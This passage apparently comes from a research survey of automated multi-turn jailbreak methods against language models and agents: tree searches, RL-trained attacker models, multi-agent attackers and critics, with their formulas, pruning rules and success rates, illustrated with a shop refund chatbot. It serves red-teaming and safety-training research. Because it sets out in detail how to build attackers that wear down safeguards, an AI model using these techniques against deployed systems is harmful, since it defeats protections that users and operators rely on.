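Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), unlike Tempest, can return to a branch it has neglected. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS to produce failed conversations with models that accept images as well as text. These conversations were needed as examples to train a safety classifier.

The judge, GPT-4o, gives a score s from 1 to 5 after each turn. It reads all the target's replies so far but none of the attacker's messages, so an alarming question cannot raise the score by itself. The search repeats four steps:

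1. **Selection.** The program starts at the top of the tree and moves down, each time to the child with the highest value. It stops at a node that has room for another child or has reached the turn limit.
2. **Expansion.** The attacker writes one new message there, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. If the target refuses, the attacker can try other messages at the same turn. After a set number of refusals, the node gets the lowest score.
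3. **Simulation.** The attacker and target continue the conversation for a few more turns as a trial. The last score becomes a reward z = (s − 1)/4, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds z to the total reward of the new node and every node above it, and adds 1 to their visit counts. It also updates each node's record of the best score found anywhere below it.

The selection step uses a formula adapted from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. For a child u of node v, the value is

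(1 − β) × Q(u)/N(u) + β × B(u) + a × P(u) × √N(v) / (1 + N(u)).

Q(u) is the child's total reward and N(u) is its number of visits, so the first term is its average reward weighted by 1 − β. B(u) is the best score found in that part of the tree, and P(u) is the score of the child's own reply. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The last term is a bonus that shrinks as the program visits the child more often. The constant a sets the size of the bonus, and β sets how much the best result counts compared with the average.

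Suppose the program has run ten rounds on the refund case, with β = 0.5 and a = 1. It has visited the branch about exceptions eight times, for a total reward of 4, a best score of 0.75 and a first-reply score of 0.5. The branch's value is 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.18, or about 0.80. The program has visited the branch about late delivery only twice, for a total reward of 0.5, a best score of 0.5 and a first-reply score of 0.5. That branch's value is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.53, or about 0.90. The program visits the late delivery branch next, although the other branch has done better on average, because two visits are too few to rule it out.

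The rule multiplies the bonus by P(u). If the program rescales P(u) in the same way as the reward, a reply with the lowest score reduces the bonus to zero. A branch that opens with a flat refusal then gets no bonus, however rarely the program has tried it. The search can return to neglected branches, but mainly to those that looked promising at the start.

Huang and colleagues ran the search against seven models on 60 goals. Its success rate ranged from 51.67% against GPT-5 mini to 100% against Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the open model that also served as the attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 90%. The rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.77%) and GPT-4o (98.21%) are impossible with exactly 60 goals. They match 45 out of 61 and 55 out of 56, so the number of goals evidently varied between models.

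These results are for a whole system, including a strong attacker and images, so they do not isolate the effect of the tree. When the researchers removed the images and resent the same text, the average score fell by 0.375 points on the five-point scale. Longer conversations tended to score higher, up to about the sixth turn. After that the scores went up and down, and there were too few long conversations to identify a trend.

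The search can continue after its first success, which is useful for testers. Huang and colleagues kept 756 failed conversations from 348 goals, because different routes to the same goal can reveal different weaknesses. If a shop's chatbot gives way both to complaints about delivery and to questions about exceptions, the shop would want to know about both, since fixing one may not fix the other.

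### When the tester cannot take a turn back

Some targets do not let a tester rewind a conversation. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, teams attacked coding assistants that other teams had built, in conversations of five turns. Attackers could not undo a turn, but they could learn from one conversation to the next. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes the system of the same name that a team from NOVA University Lisbon entered. One of its attacks, RedTreez, builds a tree from thousands of earlier conversations and uses it to choose each message in a new one. *RedTreez* (Paulo, 2025), a master's thesis, explains the tree in detail.

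The tree's nodes alternate between a strategy for the attacker, such as being assertive, and a label for the target's reply. They don't contain the messages themselves. In the first version, the label recorded whether the target had complied, refused or written nonsense, and whether the reply contained code, which made six possible labels. Two refusals in different words lead to the same node, so the program can reuse what it learned on one goal for another. For example, a tester at the shop could build the tree with complaints about kettles and use it for toasters.

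The program builds and uses the tree in three stages. First, it mainly adds new strategies. Then it runs hundreds of conversations with strategies picked at random from the tree, and records how often each path succeeds. Finally, it follows the strategies with the highest success rates. If the target gives a reply whose label is not yet in the tree, the program goes back to adding new strategies for the rest of that conversation.

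Pruning removes whole opening strategies along with everything below them. A second version of the tree, with 114 possible labels, did this automatically. Once an opening had more than 20 visits, the program dropped it if its success rate was below

max(0.4, ⅔ × j),

where j is the average success rate of all the openings. If the average is 75%, an opening must succeed at least half the time to stay. If the average is 45%, two thirds of that is 30%, so the minimum of 40% applies.

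Building the tree takes thousands of conversations with the target. Paulo reports 379 openings in the first version, with an average of 22.34 attempts each. That comes to roughly 8,500 conversations, or more than 42,000 messages to the target, not counting the openings that the program pruned. A single opening accounts for 3,622 of those attempts. A tester can reuse the tree in many later tests, but the success rates below don't count the attempts needed to build it.

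The program built this tree against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the open model DeepSeek V3 as the attacker. The two publications use different judges to score its results.

| Target | Success rate, Paulo | Success rate, Horal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 98% | 79% |
| Llama 3-70B | 81% | 91% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 85% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |

The small Llama model was the weakest of the four under Paulo's judge, but the larger one was the weakest under the judges that Horal and colleagues used. Three of the four rates differ by more than ten percentage points, so a tester cannot tell from these results which Llama model is safer. The strategies seem to transfer, since success rates were high under both sets of judges on models that weren't used to build the tree.

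The first version used fantasy role-play throughout, and the second used ordinary technical questions. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first succeeded 80% of the time and the second 59%, according to the thesis's own judge. Paulo concludes that role-play hides the attacker's purpose better. But the second version's tree drew on about a quarter as many conversations, which could explain some of the difference.

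RedTreez played little part in the contest itself. RedTWIZ had several attacks and treated choosing between them as a separate search problem. It tried each attack in a first round, then favoured those that had worked, with a bonus for those it had rarely used, much like the selection step in MCTS. In a simulation against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised the overall success rate to 65.5%, from 29% when the program used all attacks equally.

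In the team's best tournament, the planner ran 1,000 conversations against five targets and chose RedTreez for eight of them, two of which succeeded. For 296 others, it chose a much simpler attack that used five messages a model had written in advance. Horal and colleagues think RedTreez's role-play stood out too much from the requests the contest's targets usually received. These targets had also received special safety training, so RedTreez's high success rates on general-purpose models were a poor guide to how it would do against them.

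The team also trained Llama 3.1-8B to imitate the attacker on 5,000 examples from the first tree. According to the thesis's judge, it succeeded 72% to 96% of the time without consulting the tree. But if the target refused on the first turn, Llama often ignored the refusal and continued, because its training examples contained no such refusals. DialTree, another method, trains its attacker by reinforcement learning on branching conversations.

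### Breadth-first search without an attacker

Lexical Anchor Tree Search (LATS) needs no attacker model. Kulshreshtha, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Aligned LLMs via Lexical Anchor Tree Search*. The program starts from a general conversation that never states the goal. It compares the text so far with the goal, finds the important words still missing and asks the target to work them in over the next turns. It ranks rare words first because they identify the subject best. In the refund case, the missing words might be "refund", "kettle" and "45 days".

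The program explores the tree breadth-first, checking every conversation of one length before any longer ones, so the first success is the shortest that the search can find. The judge only has to answer yes or no, because the program never ranks partial concessions. Instead, the program limits the tree to a maximum depth of four and up to eight new conversations from each node, both of which are settings.

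Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested LATS against nine models, using the 520 goals of AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. Its average success rate on AdvBench was 91.2%, compared with 81.0% for the next-best method, a multi-turn attack called ActorAttack, and 77.8% for Crescendo. Among the leading models of late 2025, LATS succeeded on 98.6% of goals against GPT-5.1 and 96.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 61.4% against Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's summary gives a range of 97% to 100% for the latest GPT, Claude and Llama models, but these Claude results fall below that range. On Opus, LATS beat ActorAttack by only 2.5 percentage points and used an average of 22.6 queries, compared with 10.4 for ActorAttack.

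Longer conversations greatly increased the success rate. Against GPT-4o, it rose from 12% at the first level of the tree to 78% at the second and 100% at the fifth. Against Opus, it rose from 7% to 61% from the first level to the fifth. Going from one branch to four had a smaller effect, raising the rate against GPT-4o from 89% to 100%. Tempest reported a much larger gain from its branches. Extra branches may help less when a search already allows several turns and repeats each request.

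The paper mainly claims efficiency, reporting an average of 6.4 queries per success. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published procedure. In the depth experiment, the program sends nine messages from the first node before it examines the second level. If 88% of the goals for GPT-4o needed that second level, the average should be at least about nine queries, but the paper reports 3.9. The reported average may include only the messages in the successful conversation and omit those in failed branches.

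Kulshreshtha and colleagues also say that LATS matches Tempest with a seventh of the queries. They compare LATS's average over nine models on AdvBench with Tempest's result for GPT-4 on JailbreakBench, so the targets and goals both differ.

They compared breadth-first search with depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before it tries another, on 100 goals against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Breadth-first search averaged 7.4 queries, with a standard deviation of 13.7, and depth-first search averaged 10.6, with a standard deviation of 25.0, so most searches were short and a few were very long. If the runs were independent, the difference of 3.2 queries would be only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be chance. The greater spread for depth-first search fits the risk that a program will use many messages on a branch that leads nowhere.

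### Choosing between beam search and MCTS

The published success rates don't show which search is better, because Tempest and the search by Huang and colleagues used different targets, goals and judges. Their procedures do suggest when each is likely to waste queries.

Beam search depends on the judge scoring progress as soon as it happens. This works if the target concedes gradually and the judge scores similar concessions alike, but it fails if a useful turn scores poorly at first. Suppose the customer asks how the shop records delivery dates and the chatbot explains. The reply concedes nothing and scores 0. It might be the basis for a successful argument two turns later, but the program would have dropped that branch by then.

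MCTS can find such delayed effects because it scores a message partly by what happens in the trial turns after it. It also averages scores over several visits, so one mistaken score matters less. The judge's scores for early turns can be imprecise as long as it recognises a good ending. Consistent errors by the judge still affect both methods, because averaging does not remove them.

The trial turns use many queries, however. Suppose a tester has 50 queries for a five-turn conversation. With three trial turns after each new message, one round of MCTS takes four queries, so the tester gets 12 rounds. If each node can have three children, that is just enough to try three opening messages and three follow-ups to each. Almost every follow-up has then had only one visit, so its average is no more reliable than a single score. A beam search that writes three messages per branch and keeps three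 branches needs only 3 + 4 × 9 = 39 queries to cover all five turns.

Beam search is the better choice when the budget is small and conversations are short, provided that the judge can recognise partial progress. MCTS makes more sense when the tester can run hundreds of queries per goal and expects early replies to be a poor guide to the outcome. On an easy target, both methods send more messages than a single conversation would need. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 40% of goals at the first attempt, with about six queries.

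## Can an attacker be trained on the tree instead of searching during the test?

A tree search sends most of its queries to the model under test, and many of the methods described so far start from scratch on every goal. A developer can instead search in advance. The attacker holds many branching conversations with a practice target, and training adjusts the attacker's parameters to make conversations like the successful ones more likely. During the test, the attacker then holds one ordinary conversation per goal. The shop could practise on a cheap open model that has the 30-day rule in its instructions, then use the trained attacker to send a handful of messages to its real chatbot.

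RedTreez trained a small model to imitate successful conversations, but the model handled refusals badly because its training examples contained none. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the attacker also learns from conversations that fail.

### How rewards change the attacker

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, but a reward means little by itself, since success on an easy goal may owe nothing to the attacker's skill. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which all the trained attackers below use in some form, therefore compares several attempts at the same goal. If attempt i earns a reward of Rᵢ, its advantage is

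Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the messages in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm also limits how far one update can change the model.

Suppose the attacker tries two openings on the practice chatbot and continues each in two ways. A conversation scores 1 if the chatbot promises the refund and 0 if it doesn't.

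| Branch | Opening | Follow-up | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the shop makes exceptions | Asks whether a late delivery would count | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Asks whether the shop makes exceptions | Mentions ten years as a customer | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Demands the refund today | Threatens a bad review | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Demands the refund today | Repeats the demand | 0 | −0.58 |

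The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The question about exceptions appears in branches 1 and 2, so its advantages add up to about +1.2, while the demand's add up to about −1.2. Training therefore favours opening with the question, even though it failed in one of those branches.

Branches 1 and 2 differ only in the follow-up, so comparing them shows what the follow-up contributed. Four separate conversations might differ from the first message onwards, which would make it harder to tell which message mattered. *ATPO* (2026), a paper on training models for medical conversations, describes other work that uses trees in similar ways to estimate the value of a partial answer, explore where the model is unsure, and give credit to the right step.

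If all four branches fail, every reward equals the mean, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. This is one reason to train the attacker on a weak target, where some attempts are likely to succeed.

### How DialTree grows its trees

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) introduces DialTree, a method that trains Llama 3.1-8B as the attacker. The model often refused to write test messages, so the researchers first trained it on 397 example conversations, which also taught it to write a private note about its plan before each message. It then practised on 500 goals against Llama 3.2-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

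For each goal, the attacker writes four opening messages, and the target answers each one. The attacker then writes four continuations of each conversation, and the branching continues for up to five turns in total. A small classifier scores every reply for harm. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if any of its replies scores above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Three pruning rules keep the tree manageable:

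1. **Format.** The program drops a branch if the attacker leaves out either the note or the message.
2. **Topic.** It drops a branch if a second classifier sees more than a 10% chance that the message contradicts the goal. Indirect opening questions can therefore stay.
3. **Number.** If more than 32 branches remain at any turn, it keeps 32 of them at random.

Random selection is useful for GRPO because the method needs failures to compare with the successes, and a random sample is likely to contain both. It would be a poor way to search, and TAP and Tempest keep the best-scoring branches instead.

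A full tree takes up to 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 messages to the target, which is also TAP's maximum. Ten passes through 500 goals could take 1.7 million messages, but they all go to a small model that a tester can run privately, and the tester only has to send them once.

### Stopping the attacker from forgetting its format

The attacker uses fixed labels to mark where its note ends and its message begins. After the first stage of training, it almost always did this correctly. But during reinforcement learning, the share of outputs without a usable note or message rose above 70%, and the program had to discard them.

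Guo and colleagues think the failed conversations caused this. Early in training, about 60% of conversations had negative advantages. Training on these conversations made the attacker less likely to produce any of the text it had written in them, including the labels, even when they were written correctly.

Their solution, adaptive masking, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by M, where

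M = 0 if the token belongs to a label and the conversation's advantage is negative, and M = 1 otherwise.

With adaptive masking, training on a failed conversation discourages the attacker's messages but not its labels, while training on a successful one reinforces both. Without masking, nearly every conversation contained a malformed turn within 40 training steps, and the rewards fell almost to zero. Ignoring the labels in all conversations only delayed this to about step 60. Adaptive masking kept the share of malformed conversations below 50% for most of the training, so many were still wasted, but the rewards kept rising.

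### What the trained attacker achieved

Guo and colleagues turned off tree search for the reported tests to limit the number of queries. The attacker held one conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 HarmBench goals. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. A different model, a classifier, had supplied the rewards during training, so the attacker could not score well just by exploiting that classifier's mistakes.

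The attacker's ASR averaged 81.5% over 12 targets, ranging from 53.5% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to 90% on GPT-4.1 mini. It was 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet, where none of the eight other methods tested exceeded 26%. X-Teaming, the best of those methods overall, averaged about 37%. Most of the targets were much larger than the small Llama model the attacker practiced on and came from other companies, so what it learned was not limited to that model's weaknesses.

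It also used few queries, averaging 2.79 on the ten targets for which the paper gives a figure. At the first turn, 26.1% of conversations produced a reply with the top score. The share rose to 60% by the fourth turn and then levelled off. Attackers trained on seven-turn trees did slightly worse than those trained on five-turn trees. Guo and colleagues suspect that a single reward for such a long conversation gives too little guidance.

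Repeated sampling still helped. On Claude 4 Sonnet, allowing five attempts per goal raised the success rate from 71% to 96.5%.

### How much the tree contributed

To test the parts of the method separately, the researchers used a smaller version with 200 training goals and two branches per turn.

| Version | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
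| Without format pruning | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| Without topic pruning | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Without either | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 51.2% |
| Without the tree, but with pruning | 59.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 66.3% |

The tree added 9.8 percentage points on average, and removing both kinds of pruning lowered the result by 25 points. Training on an unpruned tree worked much worse than training on pruned conversations without a tree.

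A comparison on ten targets had similar results. The attacker averaged about 44% before reinforcement learning, about 69% after reinforcement learning without a tree, and about 77% after reinforcement learning with one. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning itself.

Even that smaller gain is uncertain, because training results vary. When Guo and colleagues trained DialTree five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 3 to 11 percentage points on five commercial targets. In another experiment with two branches, increasing the number of training goals from 200 to 500 lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 77.5% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the extra goals added noise, but an unlucky training run could also explain the drop.

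The comparison with and without the tree seems to rest on one training run of each version. The tree version did at least as well on all ten targets, but these results are not independent because they all test the same two attackers. One lucky training run could have raised every score.

The tree saves queries during training. With two branches at each turn and five turns, a full tree contains 32 conversations but only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 exchanges. Running 32 separate five-turn conversations would take 160 exchanges.

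Guo and colleagues also tested whether branching made the practice conversations more varied, using Self-BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words each text shares with the others in its group. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and lower scores mean more variety. With 1, 2, 4 and 8 branches per turn, the average scores were 0.554, 0.221, 0.160 and 0.269. Variety increased up to four branches, but with eight the attacker wrote more similar messages. The success rate in the tests also rose between one branch and four.

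The trees surprisingly scored much lower than single conversations, even though their branches share openings and should overlap more. The measure also reflects only wording, so two customers who ask for the same exception in different words would count as varied, although they expose the same fault in the chatbot.

### Training the attacker and the target together

*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* combines training with MCTS, but it searches over rewrites of a single prompt, so the attacker doesn't learn to hold a conversation. After each of four rounds of search, the program trains both the attacker and a defender, a copy of the target that learns to answer safely. Each new round uses the updated attacker and defender.

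The program uses the search records as well as the prompts it finds. It gives each path a difficulty of

d = 1 − S / (N × L),

where S is the number of successes in N attempts and L is the number of rewrites. If one attempt in ten works after two rewrites, d is 0.95. If every attempt works after one rewrite, d is 0. Training gives the attacker more credit for succeeding on difficult paths, and the defender more credit for answering rare attacks safely. The measure is rough, as the researchers acknowledge: a path of eight rewrites that works every time still gets 0.875.

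Each round also reuses old attacks that still work on the updated defender. The shop could likewise reuse every complaint that still gets a refund after a fix.

In all six tests on three open models, the trained attacker had the highest success rate of the nine methods, between 77.8% and 95.2%. However, it seems to have kept searching during the test, with a limit of 50 tree nodes per goal. Only the defender clearly works without searching once training is over.

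The defender reduced the average success rate of GCG, PAIR and TAP from 65.1% to 8.8%, compared with 11.9% for the next-best defence. It refused about two percentage points more harmless requests than the original models. The final attacker still succeeded on 17.5% of goals against the final defender, so resistance to older attacks did not guarantee equal resistance to a new one. All these rates average a judge's verdict with a simple check for refusal phrases, so they are hard to compare with results from other papers.

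Replacing the tree search with random rewriting raised the success rate against the defender by 20.7%, while discarding the difficulty weights raised it by 3.7%. The researchers don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but either way, the search helped more by finding attacks than by weighting them.

### Attackers trained without a tree

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that writes all its messages before the conversation starts. It cannot react to the replies, so an attacker playing a customer could not quote the chatbot's own admission back to it. But the attacker has far less to explore, because with b possible messages and r kinds of reply at each of d turns, there are (b × r)^d possible conversations but only b^d possible sequences of messages.

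The reward depends on the last reply alone:

reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail).

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the reply addresses the original goal, and because it multiplies the other terms, an irrelevant reply gets no reward. Removing alignment lowered the average success rate from 67.5% to 50.4%. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, which the target had no reason to refuse, and its success rate fell to zero.

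SEMA's attack success rate averaged 75.0% on 159 HarmBench goals against Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Its average on AdvBench was higher, at 80.1%, but 80% of those goals had appeared in training.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, do let the attacker react, and they calculate a separate advantage for each turn. For turn t of conversation i, they add up the judge's scores from that turn to the end, giving Rᵢₜ. The advantage is then

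Aᵢₜ = (Rᵢₜ − the group's mean at turn t) / the group's standard deviation at turn t.

Suppose a customer's first message gets the chatbot to say that exceptions exist, and the second makes it refuse everything. If the whole conversation shares one advantage, the second message could get credit for what the first achieved. Under this formula, the second message's credit depends only on the reply to it and what follows. DialTree's shared openings also help to identify which message mattered, but MJ does this without a tree.

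MJ succeeded on an average of 98.3% of goals across four open models, using 543 goals from three lists, with the HarmBench classifier judging success. It had up to three attempts per goal, and a success at any of the five turns counted. A simpler version gave every turn the same credit, based on the last reply. With one attempt per goal on Llama 3.1-8B, it succeeded on 84.1% of goals, compared with 87.8% for the version that credited each turn separately. Plain reinforcement learning on unbranched conversations can therefore produce a strong attacker.

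Park and colleagues also report 86.6% for SEMA in the same three-attempt test. But they reproduced SEMA with a smaller and older attacker model than their own, so the difference may not come from the training method.

### An attacker with neither training nor a tree

*Metis* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the attacker's parameters unchanged. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, writes the messages, while GPT-4o scores each reply from 0 to 10, explains the score and suggests what to change. This resembles PAIR, except that the attacker and target stay in one conversation of up to five turns.

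Metis averaged an 89.2% success rate on HarmBench goals across ten targets, including 76% on OpenAI's o1 and 78% on GPT-5-chat. GPT-4o both guided the attacker and judged whether it had succeeded, a weakness that TAP's tests share. Without GPT-4o's written advice, the success rate on Claude 3.7 fell from 86% to 46%.

The attacker's ability also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker in Metis, the success rate on GPT-4o fell to 38%. DialTree's attacker is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 44.5% to 86%. Training can therefore make a small model a capable attacker, while Metis depends on a large one.

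### Is the tree needed?

The four methods used different tests, so their averages do not rank them.

| Method | Tree | Practice target | Test targets | Goals | Judge | What counts as success | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree | In training only | Llama 3.2-1B | 12 open and commercial models | 200 from HarmBench | GPT-4o, 5 out of 5 | Any of 5 turns, 1 attempt | 81.5% |
| SEMA | None | Llama 3.1-8B | 2 open models and GPT-4.1 mini | 159 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | Last turn, 1 attempt | 75.0% |
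| MJ | None | Llama 3.1-8B | 4 open models | 543 from three lists | HarmBench classifier | Any of 5 turns, 3 attempts | 98.3% |
| Metis | None | None | 10 open and commercial models | HarmBench | GPT-4o, 10 out of 10 | Any of 5 turns, 1 conversation | 89.2% |

DialTree was also tested on two of the three targets in SEMA's average. Its success rate was 90% on GPT-4.1 mini and 81.5% on Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 79.8% and 70.6% for SEMA. But DialTree's attacks counted if they succeeded at any turn, while SEMA's had to succeed at the last turn. MJ's results suggest that this difference in scoring alone could explain the gap. On Llama 3.1-8B with one attempt, MJ succeeded on 87.8% of goals when any turn counted and 71.4% when only the last did, although these figures may come from separate training runs. Under the last-turn rule, SEMA scored 71.1%, almost the same as MJ.

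An attacker doesn't need a tree to reach a high success rate. The tree may still help with targets that differ greatly from the practice model, and results on GPT-OSS-20B hint at this. DialTree succeeded on 53.5% of goals against that model after practising only on a tiny Llama model. MJ, after practising on a larger Llama, succeeded on between 11% and 30% of the HarmBench goals, depending on the version, even with three attempts. When Park and colleagues trained MJ against GPT-OSS-20B, its average success rate rose to between 88% and 96%. SEMA, which doesn't use a tree, came closer to DialTree. After practising on the same larger Llama, it succeeded on 39.0% of the HarmBench goals in one attempt, although only the last reply counted.

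The attackers and judges also differed, so the tree may not explain DialTree's better result. Running DialTree with and without the tree would test this directly. Guo and colleagues did so on ten targets, but not on GPT-OSS-20B or Claude 4 Sonnet, the two targets on which DialTree did worst.

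## What is gained when several attacker agents share the work and criticise one another?

In DialTree, a single attacker plans the conversation, writes the messages and reacts to the replies. Other systems divide these jobs among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and record of the work. Papers call almost any such system "multi-agent", but the agents can work together in three quite different ways.

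Agents may divide the work, with one planning the conversation, another writing the messages and a third checking the replies. One agent may also criticise another's attempt by working out why it failed, and the diagnosis is then used to write the next one. In a debate, several attackers propose different attempts, read one another's proposals and argue about which to make. In the refund case, a planner might invent a customer who was in hospital when the kettle arrived. A critic might point out that the chatbot counts the 30 days from purchase, and debaters might disagree about whether to mention the hospital.

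A single model can do all of this. In PAIR, Chao and colleagues had the attacker itself judge how much each new prompt improved on earlier ones. In *GuardVal* (2025), one model acts in turn as translator, generator and evaluator, with different instructions for each role. Adding agents therefore mostly means making more model calls, and a fair test would let a single attacker make the same number.

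### How X-Teaming divides the work

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, describe a system with four agents. The planner, GPT-4o, writes 50 plans for each goal in batches of ten, and reads the previous batch so that it doesn't repeat itself. Each plan describes a character, a situation, an approach and the steps of a conversation. The program picks ten plans at random and tries each in a separate conversation of up to seven turns:

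1. The attacker, Qwen2.5-32B, writes a message for the current step of the plan.
2. The target answers, and the judge, GPT-4o, gives the reply a score from 1 to 5 and a reason. A score of 5 counts as success and ends the conversation.
3. If the score is at least as high as at the previous step, the attacker moves on to the next step.
4. If the score has dropped, a prompt optimiser rewrites the message up to four times, guided by the judge's reason. The program keeps the best version.
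5. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner adds new steps. It can change the approach, but it must keep the character, the situation and the earlier steps.

X-Teaming combines division of labour with criticism, but its agents don't debate. Each rewrite uses a turn, so running ten plans sends at most 70 messages to the target. The attacker, judge and optimiser make many additional calls.

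Rahman and colleagues tested the system on HarmBench and compared it with ActorAttack, the strongest earlier multi-turn method they considered.

| Target | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3-8B | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3-70B | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 66.5% |

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a larger search, with 50 plans of up to ten turns each. It could send up to 500 messages per goal but beat ActorAttack by only 1.4 percentage points. It did much better against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeding on 96.2% of goals. GPT-4o both guided the search and judged whether it had succeeded, and its verdicts matched those of HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time on average. Neither ActorAttack nor any other single attacker got the same number of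 calls, so the lead could come from the extra attempts.

The researchers also varied parts of the system, using a version of Llama 3-8B with extra safety training for conversations. The success rates are consistent with a test set of 41 goals.

| Plans | Turns | Rewrites allowed | Success rate | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 70.7% | 29 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 92.7% | 38 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 97.6% | 40 |
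| 10 | 7 | 4 | 90.2% | 37 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 92.7% | 38 |
| 40 | 7 | 0 | 97.6% | 40 |

Ten plans with two rewrites did as well as 40 plans with none, even though the 40 plans allowed four times as many messages to the target. Criticism therefore seems to reduce the number of messages needed, although it adds calls to the optimiser. But one extra turn without the optimiser helped exactly as much as one rewrite, and four rewrites did worse than two. With only 41 goals, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

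The planner more clearly helps with variety. Rahman and colleagues measured how much the plans for the same goal differed in meaning, and X-Teaming averaged 0.702 compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack. Like DialTree's Self-BLEU scores, this measure doesn't show whether the varied plans expose different faults.

Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, reran X-Teaming on 200 HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1-8B. It succeeded on 65% of them, even though they counted scores of 4 as well as 5 as successes. The DialTree paper reported an average success rate of only about 37% for X-Teaming on other targets.

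Dou and Yang then added a supervising agent that could delete failed exchanges from the conversation, and the success rate rose to 76%. The supervised version succeeded on 47 goals that the original missed, but failed on 25 that the original achieved. Of the 47 successes, 36 involved at least one deletion. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the improvement, while a standard test for paired results, applied to the counts of 47 and 25, gives about 0.01. The supervised version also had a larger budget, because the supervisor's calls were extra.

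### Safety training data from X-Teaming

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to build a training set called XGuard-Train. They started with 10,000 harmful requests, generated 30,000 conversations, and replaced the harmful replies with refusals wherever the attack had succeeded. The shop could do the same by replacing each promised refund with a polite explanation of the 30-day rule.

They then trained Llama 3.1-8B on 14,000 of these conversations, mixed with ordinary training data. The paper's text gives X-Teaming's success rate against this model as 22.6%, compared with 80.5% against a model trained on the ordinary data alone. The paper's table instead lists 52.2% for the first model and notes that this figure comes from the larger search. If the text describes the smaller search, the larger one succeeded more than twice as often against the same model.

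The training also reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%. Training on an older dataset from ActorAttack's designers reduced it further, to 8.9%, but gave much less protection against X-Teaming.

### Who should criticise a failed attempt?

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested criticism separately from the writing of new attacks. The targets were AI agents that use software to handle customer records, code and similar work. The tasks come from the benchmark in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which simulates that software. A program determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the final state of the simulation, such as whether the agent issued a refund, rather than having a language model judge the reply.

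After each failed attempt, a critic identifies the decision at which the attempt failed, what blocked it and what should change. A proposer uses this diagnosis to write the next attempt, and the program resets the simulation before trying it. The target itself or a separate session can play either role.

When the target acts as the critic, the program asks it about the failure in the same session, so it still has its instructions, the results from its tools and any reasoning the software exposes. A separate critic sees only the record the program passes on. In the refund case, the chatbot might explain that it counted the 30 days from the date on the receipt, which a critic reading only the refusal would have to guess.

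The same model played every role within each comparison, so differences in ability between models cannot explain the results. The main test used GPT-5.1 with two kinds of agent software and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a third. In direct attacks, the attacker sends the agent instructions as a user would, while in indirect attacks it plants text in material the agent reads.

| Critic | Proposer | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Overall |
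|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

Making the target the critic raised the overall success rate by 5.9 percentage points, but making it the proposer as well lowered the rate by 17 points. To find out what made the target a good critic, the researchers removed its reasoning from the session but kept everything else. This lowered the success rate by 6 to 17 points in all four settings they tried.

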